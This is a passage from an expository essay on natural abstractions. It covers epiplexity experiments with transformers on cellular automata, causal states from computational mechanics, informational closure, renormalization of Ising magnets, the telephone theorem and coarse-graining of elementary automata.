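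Rule 15 is easy to learn because each step flips every cell's colour and 48 flips cancel out, so the final row is the first one moved 48 places. Over the same 48 steps, the networks treated rule 30's output as pure noise. Rule 54 takes no more space to write down than rule 30, yet it produced a great deal of learnable structure. But rule 30 is not hard to learn over a few steps. In another test, a transformer predicted eight steps of rule 30 as well as theory allows, although it did persistently worse than the theoretical optimum at recovering the starting row from the result.

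But an ordinary computer can run any of these rules for 48 steps with 3,072 cell updates per row, far less arithmetic than even the smallest network needed. If the search had covered all programs, as the definition requires, rule 30 would have counted as simple at these budgets. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture as a source of error and expect it to be minor in most cases, but for these automata it determines the result. The experiment measures what a transformer treats as random after ordinary training, which is useful to know but differs from what a time limit alone would force a learner to treat as random.

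*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) gives another sign of how much architecture matters. A standard two-layer transformer scored 25.8 out of 100 on unseen worlds. The score rose to 99.9 when the network could directly use each cell's three-by-three neighbourhood in the last frame, which added only about a thousand parameters to the model's 166,000.

### Gliders or brute force

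A limited learner might predict rule 54 by tracking gliders, small patterns that travel along the row. Knowing how fast gliders move and what happens when they collide would let the learner skip most of the steps in between. Simulating the rule takes many steps but needs very few bits. A model that uses gliders needs extra bits to describe them, because they aren't part of the rule.

Finzi and colleagues tested this trade-off over 64 steps of rule 54. Some transformers predicted the final row directly. Others, which they call looped models, predicted intermediate rows first and used them to predict the final one. The intermediate rows counted towards both the time and the description length. With small budgets, the direct models gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, their predictions improved and their epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, a looped model did better, and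 both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Only the looped model with 16 stages, each covering four steps, beat the direct models. Using two, four or eight stages gave no advantage, probably because each stage covered too many steps to make up for the time and description length that another row added.

The result fits a simple account in which a learner simulates a system if a short simulation fits within its budget. If none does, a longer model with higher-level patterns can be worth its extra bits, provided those patterns predict well enough. Finzi and colleagues call a system epiplexity-emergent if a slower and a faster learner need nearly the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the slower one needs more to predict many steps, and this gap keeps widening as the system grows. They suspect that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton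 with gliders and other moving patterns, meets this definition, but they haven't proved it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a learner would make the switch by itself. No single network started with gliders and then discovered the rule. The experimenters compared the direct models with looped models, which they trained on the intermediate rows. A learner that sees only the first and last rows would not have that data. Epiplexity drops because a different model gives the shortest description.

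Finzi and colleagues inferred from the losses that the direct models had probably learned gliders, but they did not observe any inside the networks. No published study appears to have looked for gliders inside a transformer trained on rule 54. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) comes closest, examining the internal representations of two-layer transformers trained on many automata, but it investigates how they infer an unknown rule from examples, not whether they represent moving patterns. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) also concerns the rules, testing whether networks can work out parts of a rule that are never shown directly in training.

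The networks might have found a shortcut that involves neither gliders nor step-by-step simulation. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) discusses machines that change state with each input. A transformer can predict such a machine's state after T inputs by working through the steps in order, which takes a number of layers proportional to T, or by combining steps in parallel, which takes a number proportional to only log T. This result doesn't cover cellular automata, but it shows that skipping steps needn't involve patterns a person would recognise. Some automata also obey exact laws at a coarser scale, which would give a learner another option. One could test directly whether a network uses gliders by trying to read a glider's position from the network's activity, then altering that encoded position and checking whether the predicted collision moves accordingly.

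### Structure that the source lacks

In a chaotic system, the useful structure can be a probability distribution. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, three short equations whose solutions trace a butterfly shape. The model had to predict the system's state after small errors in the starting state had grown about ten-trillion-fold. Knowing the starting state hardly improved its predictions, but it learned roughly how often the system visits each part of the butterfly over the long run, which isn't written explicitly in the equations. This is the behaviour we would expect from Wentworth's argument about gas.

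A learner may also need to infer what its data leave out. In one experiment, a table set the probability of each of eight symbols coming next, given the current one. The networks saw only part of the table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from it. They learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequence did no such estimation. Epiplexity was higher than when the networks saw either the whole table or none of it. In a harder version, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 with up to five starting cells hidden. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, and the computing needed grew exponentially, as it would if the networks were trying every possible combination of hidden values.

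The order of the data can also change which structure is worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the board is harder. With enough compute, the board-first order gave both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first network did about as well as the moves-first network on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The order makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, but two learners with limited compute could see the same games in different orders and end up with different models of chess.

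### Why natural data may never reach the threshold

Finzi and colleagues expect that, for any realistic computing budget, learners will keep finding more structure in photographs and text as they compute more. If the rule 54 result carried over to such data, learners with enough computing would eventually drop everyday concepts and simulate physics. But simulating the physical processes behind a photograph would take more computing than any physically possible learner could do.

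Their measurements cover only the range below any such threshold. They compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the networks, mostly exact pixel values. Estimates for a trillion tokens, extrapolated from published scaling laws (formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger networks), also ranked language highest and images lowest. Re-encoding the images with some pixel detail removed raised their epiplexity considerably, perhaps because it let the networks concentrate on larger features.

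More structure isn't always more useful. In one comparison, favouring the text sources on which a network was improving fastest did raise both epiplexity and performance on other tasks. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) develops this into a way of choosing training data. But Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, whatever its content. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a network stores the concept of a tree or some unfamiliar combination of features that predicts the same pixels.

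The scaling laws also can't show whether a switch to simulation would ever happen. With the constants that Finzi and colleagues use for language, their formula gives about 90 billion bits of structure for a trillion tokens, even with unlimited computing. That is 900,000 times the 100,000 bits guessed earlier for the physical laws, the starting state and the address. The formula extends a smooth curve from networks that people have trained, none of which came close to simulating the physics behind its data. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that such smooth trends can miss sudden changes like the one in rule 54. Their expectation about natural data therefore depends mainly on how much computing it takes to simulate physics, and on that basis it is plausible. A learner without enough computing for the simulation has to predict in some other way, perhaps by using everyday concepts.

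## Which variables does the best possible predictor keep track of?

To predict, a learner has to remember something about what it has already seen. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since the late 1980s, identifies the least that a perfect predictor must remember. It measures only the memory that prediction needs, not program length or running time, so its answer doesn't depend on the choice of programming language.

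### Causal states

Suppose a source emits an endless sequence of symbols, and an observer wants the probability of everything it might emit next. Many different pasts lead to the same forecast. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group two pasts together whenever

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2), for every future of every length.

Each such group is a causal state. A fair coin has only one, because past flips don't change the odds of the next. The repeating sequence 00110011… has four, one for each position in the cycle. A source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit has three, which we can call "0 next", "1 next" and "random next".

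The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. If two pasts give the same probabilities for every future, they also give the same probabilities for the futures that begin with a 1, so they still lead to the same causal state after a 1 arrives. A predictor can therefore store only the causal state and update it with each symbol. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine of the process. For the 0-1-random source, the epsilon-machine is a loop of three states.

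The average memory this takes is the entropy of the causal states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call the statistical complexity:

C = −Σ p log p, summed over the causal states,

where p is the share of the time that the process spends in a state. The 0-1-random source spends a third of its time in each, so C = log 3, or about 1.58 bits.

### Why no other memory does better

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into states and forecasting from the state alone. They first prove that none of these alternatives can forecast better than the causal states. A state computed from the past can't contain more information about the future than the whole past does, and the causal state already keeps all of that information.

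They then prove that no equally good predictor uses less memory. If a predictor put pasts from two different causal states into one of its own states, its forecast there would be an average of two different forecasts, which increases the uncertainty. So an equally good predictor can only subdivide the causal states. For the 0-1-random source, a predictor might also store the latest random bit until the next symbol arrives. It would need about 1.92 bits of memory instead of 1.58, and its forecasts would be no better.

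Finally, they prove that the causal states are unique. Any other predictor that forecasts equally well with the same amount of memory has the same states under different names, except perhaps for pasts with probability zero.

All perfect predictors of the same data that use no more memory than they need converge on the same distinctions between pasts, whatever they are built from. A perfect predictor that uses extra memory still has the causal states in a weak sense, since some function of its memory gives the current causal state, though that function might be very long to write out.

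The proofs assume that symbols and time steps are discrete, that the data form a single sequence with no spatial layout, that the source's statistics stay the same over time, and that the predictor knows the exact probability of every sequence but uses no information from outside the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect the results to extend to continuous values and continuous time, but they are unsure how informative the theory would be for a source whose statistics change. The predictor must also forecast futures of every length. A predictor that only had to forecast the next few symbols and then stop could merge some causal states and use less memory.

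### Predicting can be harder than generating

The 0-1-random source needs only three states and a coin to generate its output. To predict that output, an observer who starts watching partway through must also work out which state the source is in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this source to explain the difference between generating a sequence and predicting it.

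The observer's belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the source, written as a row of numbers η. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1),

where the final 1 stands for a column of ones. The numerator multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of emitting x from there, and sorts the results by where the source goes next. The denominator is the total probability of x, so the new beliefs add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.

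Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in the three states, in the order (0 next, 1 next, random next), and then sees a 1. "0 next" can't have produced it. "1 next" would certainly have produced it and moved to "random next", so "random next" gets a weight of 1/3. "Random next" would have produced it half the time and moved to "0 next", so "0 next" gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing by the total weight, 1/2, gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). Another 1 gives (1, 0, 0), because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random one. Two 0s in a row also identify the state, since they must be a random 0 followed by the fixed one.

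| Seen so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance of 0 next | Chance that the next two symbols are 00, 01, 10, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| 11 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 00 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

An observer gives even odds for the next symbol after seeing nothing, after seeing 10 and after seeing 01, but the longer forecasts differ. After 10, for example, the next two symbols cannot both be 0, while after 01 they are both 0 with probability one half.

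A learner that is scored one symbol at a time still has to distinguish these cases. Suppose the next symbol is a 1. The chance that a 0 follows is then 2/3 for the observer who had seen nothing, 1/2 for the one who had seen 10, and 1 for the one who had seen 01. A learner that had merged the three cases would now predict worse. This argument applies most directly to a predictor that passes a single memory from step to step. A transformer can instead reread its input, but Shai and colleagues found that trained transformers represent such distinctions too.

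An observer of this source knows the source's state after at most three symbols. Until then, the observer may pass through four temporary belief states, in addition to the three lasting ones that match the causal states.

With other sources, the uncertainty never ends. One example, the simple nondeterministic source, has only two hidden states, A and B. In its simplest version, the source always emits a 1 from A, then stays there or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. A 0 therefore shows that the source is in A. After n 1s in a row, the update rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 1) that it is in A, so the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is

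n / (2n + 2).

The probability that the next symbol is a 0 starts at zero just after a 0, then rises with each successive 1 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half. Each number of 1s since the last 0 gives a different forecast, so the process has infinitely many causal states. The perfect predictor has to keep this count, although the source contains no counter. The count measures how much the observer has learned about which state the source is in.

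Even the best predictor's variables needn't correspond to parts of the system it predicts. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same sequence. An observer can't tell from the data alone which one produced it, though the data do determine the causal states.

### The same world through different instruments

The causal states are unique only for a given choice of observations. The doubling map from earlier, which shifts a number's binary digits to the left, is an example. With a random starting point, the first digit after the point at each step looks like a coin flip, so an observer who sees only that digit needs just one causal state. An observer who sees the whole number can predict everything that follows, and needs a separate causal state for every number between 0 and 1. Both observers are watching the same system, and both predict what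 they see as well as possible.

Even when learners use the same instruments, they can describe the same unique grouping of pasts with different variables. A learner that stores the spinning gear's rotation speed and temperature has the same causal states as one that stores the two blends of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out the blends.

Causal states are also much finer than human concepts, because they discard only information that doesn't affect any forecast. Suppose a camera films a tree, and the wind briefly uncovers a knot in the bark before leaves hide it again. The odds of what the camera will record at the next gust depend on whether it has already recorded the knot, so pasts with and without the knot belong to different causal states. The word "tree" covers an enormous number of such states.

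The theory also does not limit the computing needed to find causal states. In principle, a few hundred bits from the pseudorandom generator described earlier are enough to identify its 256-bit seed. Pasts generated from different seeds therefore belong to different causal states, although no real computer could tell them apart.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) write in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* that many processes, perhaps most, have infinite statistical complexity, so no learner could store their causal states, even with unlimited computing. The simple nondeterministic source also has infinitely many causal states, but its statistical complexity is only about 2.7 bits because long runs of 1s are rare.

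### Levels that predict themselves

People usually observe the world coarsely, and some coarse views work better than others. The result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons in the computer are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when a natural system has a level that is similarly independent of the details below it.

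Let X be the detailed process and let Z be a high-level process that a coarse-graining f produces from it, so that Z = f(X) at each moment. The high level is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for futures of every length, where I is mutual information. In other words, someone who wants to predict Z gains nothing by looking at X.

In a standard model of gas in two connected chambers, for example, a molecule chosen at random at each step moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays put. If z of the n molecules are in the left chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Both probabilities depend only on z, so knowing which molecules are where doesn't help predict the count. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts, and a simulation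 could track the count alone.

Rosas and colleagues also define closure in terms of causal states. One can group the pasts of Z by their forecasts for Z, as usual, or group the pasts of X by their forecasts for Z. They call the high level causally closed if the two groupings match, and prove that this happens exactly when the level is informationally closed. Despite their name, causal states show the effects of intervening on the system only if X includes everything relevant. Otherwise they are just the best available summary for forecasting.

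A second theorem shows that if a coarse-graining of the current state is closed, the high-level causal states are a coarse-graining of the low-level ones. In that case, an observer who tracks molecules can obtain the causal states of an observer who tracks only counts by merging some of their own.

Without closure, the causal states of a coarser observation may not be a coarse-graining of the original system's causal states. Rosas and colleagues describe a system that moves among states a, b and c. Its next move has the same probabilities from a as from b, so an observer who sees the exact state needs only two causal states. A second observer sees only whether the system is in a. The system never moves from c to b, and it returns to a with different probabilities from b and from c. The longer it stays away from a, the likelier it is to be in c, so the second observer's forecast changes slightly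 with each step away from a. This observer therefore needs infinitely many causal states, which can't be a coarse-graining of the first observer's two.

People who can see only the high level can't always tell whether it is closed. Suppose a system has four states and starts in a random one. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4, always with equal odds. If an observer sees only whether the system is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}, the sequence of pairs looks exactly like fair coin flips, but an observer who sees the exact state can always predict the next pair.

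Closed levels can also nest. Rosas and colleagues consider a random walk on a network of tightly connected communities with weaker links between them. Suppose there are two communities of 10 points and three of 20. The current community predicts the next one as well as the exact point does, and the size of the current community is enough to predict the size of the next. The walk therefore has one level with 80 states (the points), one with five (the communities) and one with two (the sizes). Not all closed levels nest, however. If a system consists of two unrelated machines, each machine is a closed level and neither contains the other.

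Some closed levels are ones a person might choose. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, each neuron is on or off and the connections store a set of patterns. How similar the network's activity is to each stored pattern now predicts how similar it will be later, and knowing the state of every neuron would not improve the prediction. Someone could therefore follow which memory the network is recalling and ignore the individual neurons.

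There are other closed levels that nobody would choose. In the cellular automaton called rule 150, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. On a closed ring, each black cell counts towards three cells in the next row, so the total number of black cells stays odd or stays even. This odd-or-even level is closed, and its current value perfectly predicts its next one, but a person looking at the pattern would hardly notice it. Random noise that is independent of everything else is also closed, because nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues exclude such noise because its epsilon-machine has only one state, but this test doesn't exclude the odd-or-even level, whose epsilon-machine has two.

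Closure is therefore a reasonable account of why some high-level descriptions work, but it doesn't identify which ones humans use. Exact closure is also rare, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge. The gas model is closed because the molecules are interchangeable, whereas a mutation in one cell of a tree can change what happens to the whole tree. Everyday objects are at best approximately closed, and an approximation requires deciding which errors are acceptable.

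### Fewer states, more error

Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, turn this decision into a trade-off between memory and prediction. A learner assigns pasts to states R, possibly at random, and chooses the assignment that minimises

I(past; R) + β I(past; future | R).

The first term is the amount of information the learner stores about the past. The second is the predictive information it loses, which is the information about the future that the past contains but R does not. β sets how many extra bits the learner will store to avoid losing one bit of predictive information. When β is small, all pasts share one state. As β grows, the states split, and the learner assigns each past mostly to the states whose forecasts are closest to the forecast from that past. These states are called lossy causal states.

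*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proves that this method recovers the exact causal states as the penalty on memory falls towards zero. With no penalty at all, however, states that predict equally well but use more memory than necessary score just as well. A learner therefore needs at least a slight preference for less memory, in addition to accurate prediction, to single out the causal states.

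Still and Crutchfield tried the method on the simple nondeterministic source, using pasts of five symbols and futures of two. A perfect predictor then needs six states, but much smaller models do nearly as well.

| States | Memory in bits | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Still and Crutchfield consider three states a good compromise, because the loss rises steeply with fewer. Two of the three closely match the two most distinctive causal states, and the third covers the rest. The three states probably record whether there have been no 1s, one 1 or more than one 1 since the last 0. This grouping looks much more like a human concept than an endless count does, and learners with somewhat different values of β might well all find it.

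Other processes have no such natural stopping point. In the sequence 00110011…, a perfect predictor stores two bits to identify the position in the cycle, and each bit of memory adds exactly one bit of predictive information. The two-state model that Still and colleagues found tracks whether the next two symbols will match. A model that tracks only the next symbol, or only the symbol after it, does exactly as well. Each of these three models stores one bit and captures half of the predictive information, but the state of one gives no information about the state of another. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't carry over to lossy states, and two learners with the same data, memory and measure of error can end up with completely different variables.

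Finding lossy states also takes a lot of computation if a learner has to compare raw pasts, since there are about 10^30 different sequences of 100 binary symbols. Marzen and Crutchfield show that one can instead find the causal states first and then compress those. This helps a lot when the causal states are few or easy to approximate, but it assumes that somebody has already solved perfect prediction.

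The choice of what counts as an error matters even more. Still and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of loss is right for every purpose. For sequences, they consider the future the natural thing to preserve, and their measure counts every bit of predictive information equally. For a camera pointed at a street, this could make the texture of a brick wall more important than whether a passer-by is a friend, because the texture affects far more pixels. People care about the friend for reasons unrelated to the number of pixels.

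A learner with a task other than prediction may not need the causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield say it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule of behaviour does not use them. In a biological example from Marzen and Crutchfield, slime mould cells gather to form a fruiting body, and each cell tracks only how the concentration of one chemical, cyclic AMP, varies around it. That is a tiny part of what a perfect predictor of the cell's surroundings would store, but it is enough for the cell to decide which way to move.

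## Which variables still matter at large scales?

A learner that counts every bit of predictive information equally may give more weight to a brick wall than to a friend. Physicists often instead keep only the variables that still have an effect at larger scales. They developed this approach mainly for magnets, where it explains why substances made of very different atoms can behave alike.

### Blocks of spins

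The Ising model is a simplified magnet, usually drawn as a grid of spins that each point up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, while heat flips them at random. On a square grid, most spins point the same way at low temperatures, and about half point each way at high ones. At the critical temperature in between, aligned spins form patches of every size.

In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed describing such a magnet by larger and larger blocks of spins. The procedure, called renormalization, divides the grid into small squares and replaces each with a single spin that points the way most of the spins in it do. It then shrinks the picture until the blocks are as close together as the spins were, finds the temperature and magnetic field that would make an ordinary Ising magnet look like this, and repeats. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic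 Lattice* (2022) describes how Kenneth Wilson turned Kadanoff's argument into a general theory a few years later.

A single line of spins shows it exactly. Let c be the average product of two neighbours, counting up as 1 and down as −1, so that c is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. Instead of taking votes, drop every other spin. The spins that remain were two places apart, and their average product is

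c′ = c².

The result is another Ising chain with a weaker link between neighbours. Starting from 0.9, c falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. The chain looks hotter at each step, until its spins are practically independent.

On a square grid the calculation doesn't stay this simple. As *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) explains, removing spins creates direct interactions between more distant neighbours, interactions among groups of four, and infinitely many others. Kadanoff's hypothesis was that near the critical temperature only two quantities matter: t, the distance of the temperature from its critical value, and h, the strength of the outside magnetic field. If each block is b spins wide, then on a square grid

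t′ = b t and h′ = b^(15/8) h.

In general, a step multiplies a quantity by b^y. Physicists call the quantity relevant if y is positive, because it grows, and irrelevant if y is negative, because it shrinks. If y is zero, the quantity is marginal, and we can't tell from this calculation whether it will eventually matter. After ten steps with b = 2, each block covers a square 1,024 spins wide. A small t has become 1,024 times larger, while a quantity with y = −2 has shrunk to less than a millionth of its original size.

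Kadanoff later called this "a sort of focusing" in *Theories of Matter* (2010). Systems that differ only in irrelevant quantities end up looking the same, and physicists say they belong to the same universality class. The three-dimensional Ising magnet is in the same class as a fluid at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. The class depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins, and hardly at all on the atoms. Universality is probably the best-supported example of large-scale behaviour that depends on only a few numbers.

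The rule for summarising a block still has to suit the system. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so at low temperatures the grid looks like a chessboard. Every two-by-two block then has two spins up and two down, and the vote always ties. Reversing the spins on the white squares before voting would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew the pattern would think of it. Some quantities, called "dangerously irrelevant", also can't be safely ignored even though they shrink at every step, because they still affect the large-scale behaviour. This happens in Ising magnets with more than four dimensions.

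### Choosing a summary by what it reveals far away

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, used a neural network to find the rule for summarising part of a system. They divided the system into a block V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. They trained the network to produce a fixed-size summary H of the block that maximised the mutual information I(H; E). The buffer keeps short-range correlations from contributing to I(H; E). The network learned from sample configurations alone, without a formula for the system's energy.

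When the network summarized a two-by-two block of Ising spins with a single spin, it gave all four spins equal weight, which amounts to Kadanoff's majority vote. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the method repeatedly to grids of 128 by 128 spins. They located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated a number that describes how correlations spread near that temperature as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

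Koch-Janusz and Ringel's other, harder test used the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid so that every point belongs to exactly one domino. A mathematical mapping shows that the useful large-scale variables behave like the horizontal and vertical parts of an electric field, rather than like individual dominoes. The network found these fields without being given the mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins that tended to agree with each other but had no connection to anything else. These pairs formed a conspicuous local pattern, but the network did not include it in the variables it learned.

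Standard networks trained to reproduce the probabilities of the dimer data learned quite different patterns. A learner that only models its data therefore needn't prioritize what matters at a distance, since most of the detail it has to explain is local. A network with more capacity might well learn both kinds of pattern, but the ones that matter at a distance would not necessarily stand out.

When Koch-Janusz and Ringel let the network use two variables in its summary, one tracked the vertical field and the other tracked the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields, a blend like those in the spinning-gear example.

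### Simple laws for the blocks

A poor summary can make the law for the blocks complicated, with direct interactions between blocks that are far apart. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, proved that a perfect summary avoids this. They call a summary perfect if

I(H; E) = I(V; E),

which means that it keeps everything the block reveals about its environment.

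Suppose each block in a chain interacts only with its neighbours. Given the full state of one block, the environment on its left is independent of the environment on its right. A perfect summary of the block gives the same probabilities for the environment as the full state does, so the two sides are also independent given the summary alone. The law for the summaries therefore needs no term that directly links summaries on opposite sides of a block. With mild extra assumptions, the argument works in any number of dimensions. It connects large-scale relevance to short descriptions, because a law that links only neighbouring blocks has fewer terms.

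Perfect summaries are rarely possible. A single up-or-down spin holds at most one bit, but a block may share more information than that with its environment, or share it in a form that one spin can't capture. Lenggenhager and colleagues have no proof for imperfect summaries, but in the Ising chains they tested, including some with random gaps, the unwanted terms shrank as the summary captured more of the distant information.

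Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, asked what happens when a learner must also pay for the size of its summary. They used the information bottleneck, a method from the theory of compression, which chooses the summary that minimises

I(V; H) − β I(H; E).

Still and Crutchfield used essentially the same trade-off for sequences, with the past in place of the block and the future in place of the environment. The best summary stores nothing until β reaches a threshold, where it starts to track one feature. It adds others one by one as β increases further.

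Gordon and colleagues proved that, with a thick enough buffer, the feature that appears first is the most relevant one in the renormalization sense. In the two-dimensional Ising magnet, this feature is the magnetisation, which measures how strongly the spins favour one direction. Every feature's influence fades across the buffer, but the most relevant feature's fades slowest, so across a thick buffer it has much more influence than the others. The proof covers systems that have short-range interactions and are described by a field theory. A numerical test on a cylinder with a circumference of only three spins agreed closely with the proof.

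The natural abstraction hypothesis needs abstractions to form a roughly discrete set, so features that appear one at a time are encouraging evidence for it. But the ranking can't separate features that fade at the same rate. Turning the dimer grid by 90 degrees exchanges the horizontal and vertical fields, so the two fields rank equally, as do blends of them. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) used this ambiguity to identify a system's symmetries in *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*. They ran a much faster version of the method many times on the same system and inferred the symmetries from the variation among the resulting summaries.

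### The telephone theorem

Wentworth reached a similar idea without magnets or blocks in *The Telephone Theorem*, which is named after the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the nth whisper, and suppose that each whisper depends only on the one before. Nobody along the line can add information about the original, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) never rises. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and late in the line each whisper loses almost no information. Wentworth concludes that in the long run, information is either almost perfectly conserved or lost.

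A step conserves the information perfectly only if there is some quantity that can be read off either whisper with the same result:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. If every child preserved the length of the message, that length would be an example. Successive moments in a sealed box of gas also form such a line, and the gas's conserved energy corresponds to the message's length.

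The constraint may hold only approximately after any finite number of steps. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, discarding the older pieces each time. Each cut adds an independent error of about 1 millimetre. After 100 rounds, a typical piece is off by about 10 millimetres, but the average length of all the pieces in that round is off by only about 1 millimetre. Although individual pieces need not match the ones they were copied from, their average changes less and less from round to round, and it carries the surviving information about the original.

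Lang, Jenner and Chan wrote out a proof in *Natural Abstractions*. fₙ can be the set of probabilities for the original message given the nth whisper, and the proof shows that these probabilities converge as n grows. One reader of Wentworth's post found this close to a tautology, since the probabilities obviously contain whatever the whisper reveals about the original, and a quantity that never rises and can't go below zero has to level off.

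The theorem puts no limit on the size of the surviving summary. If every child repeats the message perfectly, the summary is the whole message. In *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their essay, Lang, Jenner and Chan point out that Wentworth has sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries. Most physical systems plausibly have such summaries, but that is a claim about our universe that the theorem doesn't prove. The appendix also notes that the theorem summarises the distant whisper for inferring the source, whereas an abstraction of a tree should summarise the tree for predicting distant things.

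Sometimes no information survives over large distances. In the chain of spins where neighbours have an average product of 0.9, spins 50 places apart have an average product of about 0.005, and the information two spins share falls to zero in the limit as the distance between them grows. The telephone theorem then yields an empty summary. Renormalization is more useful here because it compares how fast different features fade, which still gives an answer at the finite distances where most human concepts apply. Lang, Jenner and Chan observe that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would wipe out information about it long before that information reached another galaxy.

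### Cellular automata with more than one large-scale law

Magnets near their critical temperature are special cases. To see how often simple rules have simpler large-scale versions, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched all 256 elementary cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells that Finzi and colleagues used to train their transformers. A coarse-graining P replaces each block of N cells with one new cell. It is valid if some rule B for the new cells satisfies

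P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x,

where A^N means N steps of the original rule A. Running the automaton and then coarse-graining has to give the same row as coarse-graining first and then running the simpler rule. Anyone who wants only the coarse picture can then forget the original cells.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups follow rule 128, which makes a cell black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

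One can check this by hand. Under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A group of three cells is therefore all black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring groups were all black at the start, which is rule 128. Large black regions shrink steadily from the edges, however chaotic their surroundings are.

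This large-scale law is exact but often not very informative. If each cell starts out black or white at random, one group in eight is black. That share falls to one in 512 after one coarse step and to about one in 33,000 after two. The row of groups is soon almost entirely white, while the underlying cells still form a complicated pattern.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. They describe several in more detail in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

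| Rule | Cells per block | What the new cell records | What the new cells do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | Whether the two cells match | Follow rule 150 |
| 146 | 3 | Whether all three are black | Follow rule 128 |
| 146 | 6 | Almost everything (62 of 64 patterns stay distinct) | Follow a rule with 62 colours |
| 184 | 2 | The number of black cells | Follow a rule with three colours |
| 110 | 5 | Whether the block is white, black, white, black, white | Turn white after one step and stay white |

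Rule 146 appears twice because it has at least two valid coarse-grainings, which discard very different details. The six-cell version merges only patterns whose differences die out after a few steps, so it loses nothing that matters in the long run. The three-cell version merges patterns whose differences can spread through the whole row. It works because those differences never affect whether a group is entirely black. The details it discards are therefore unnecessary for tracking large black regions, but they are needed to predict individual cells.

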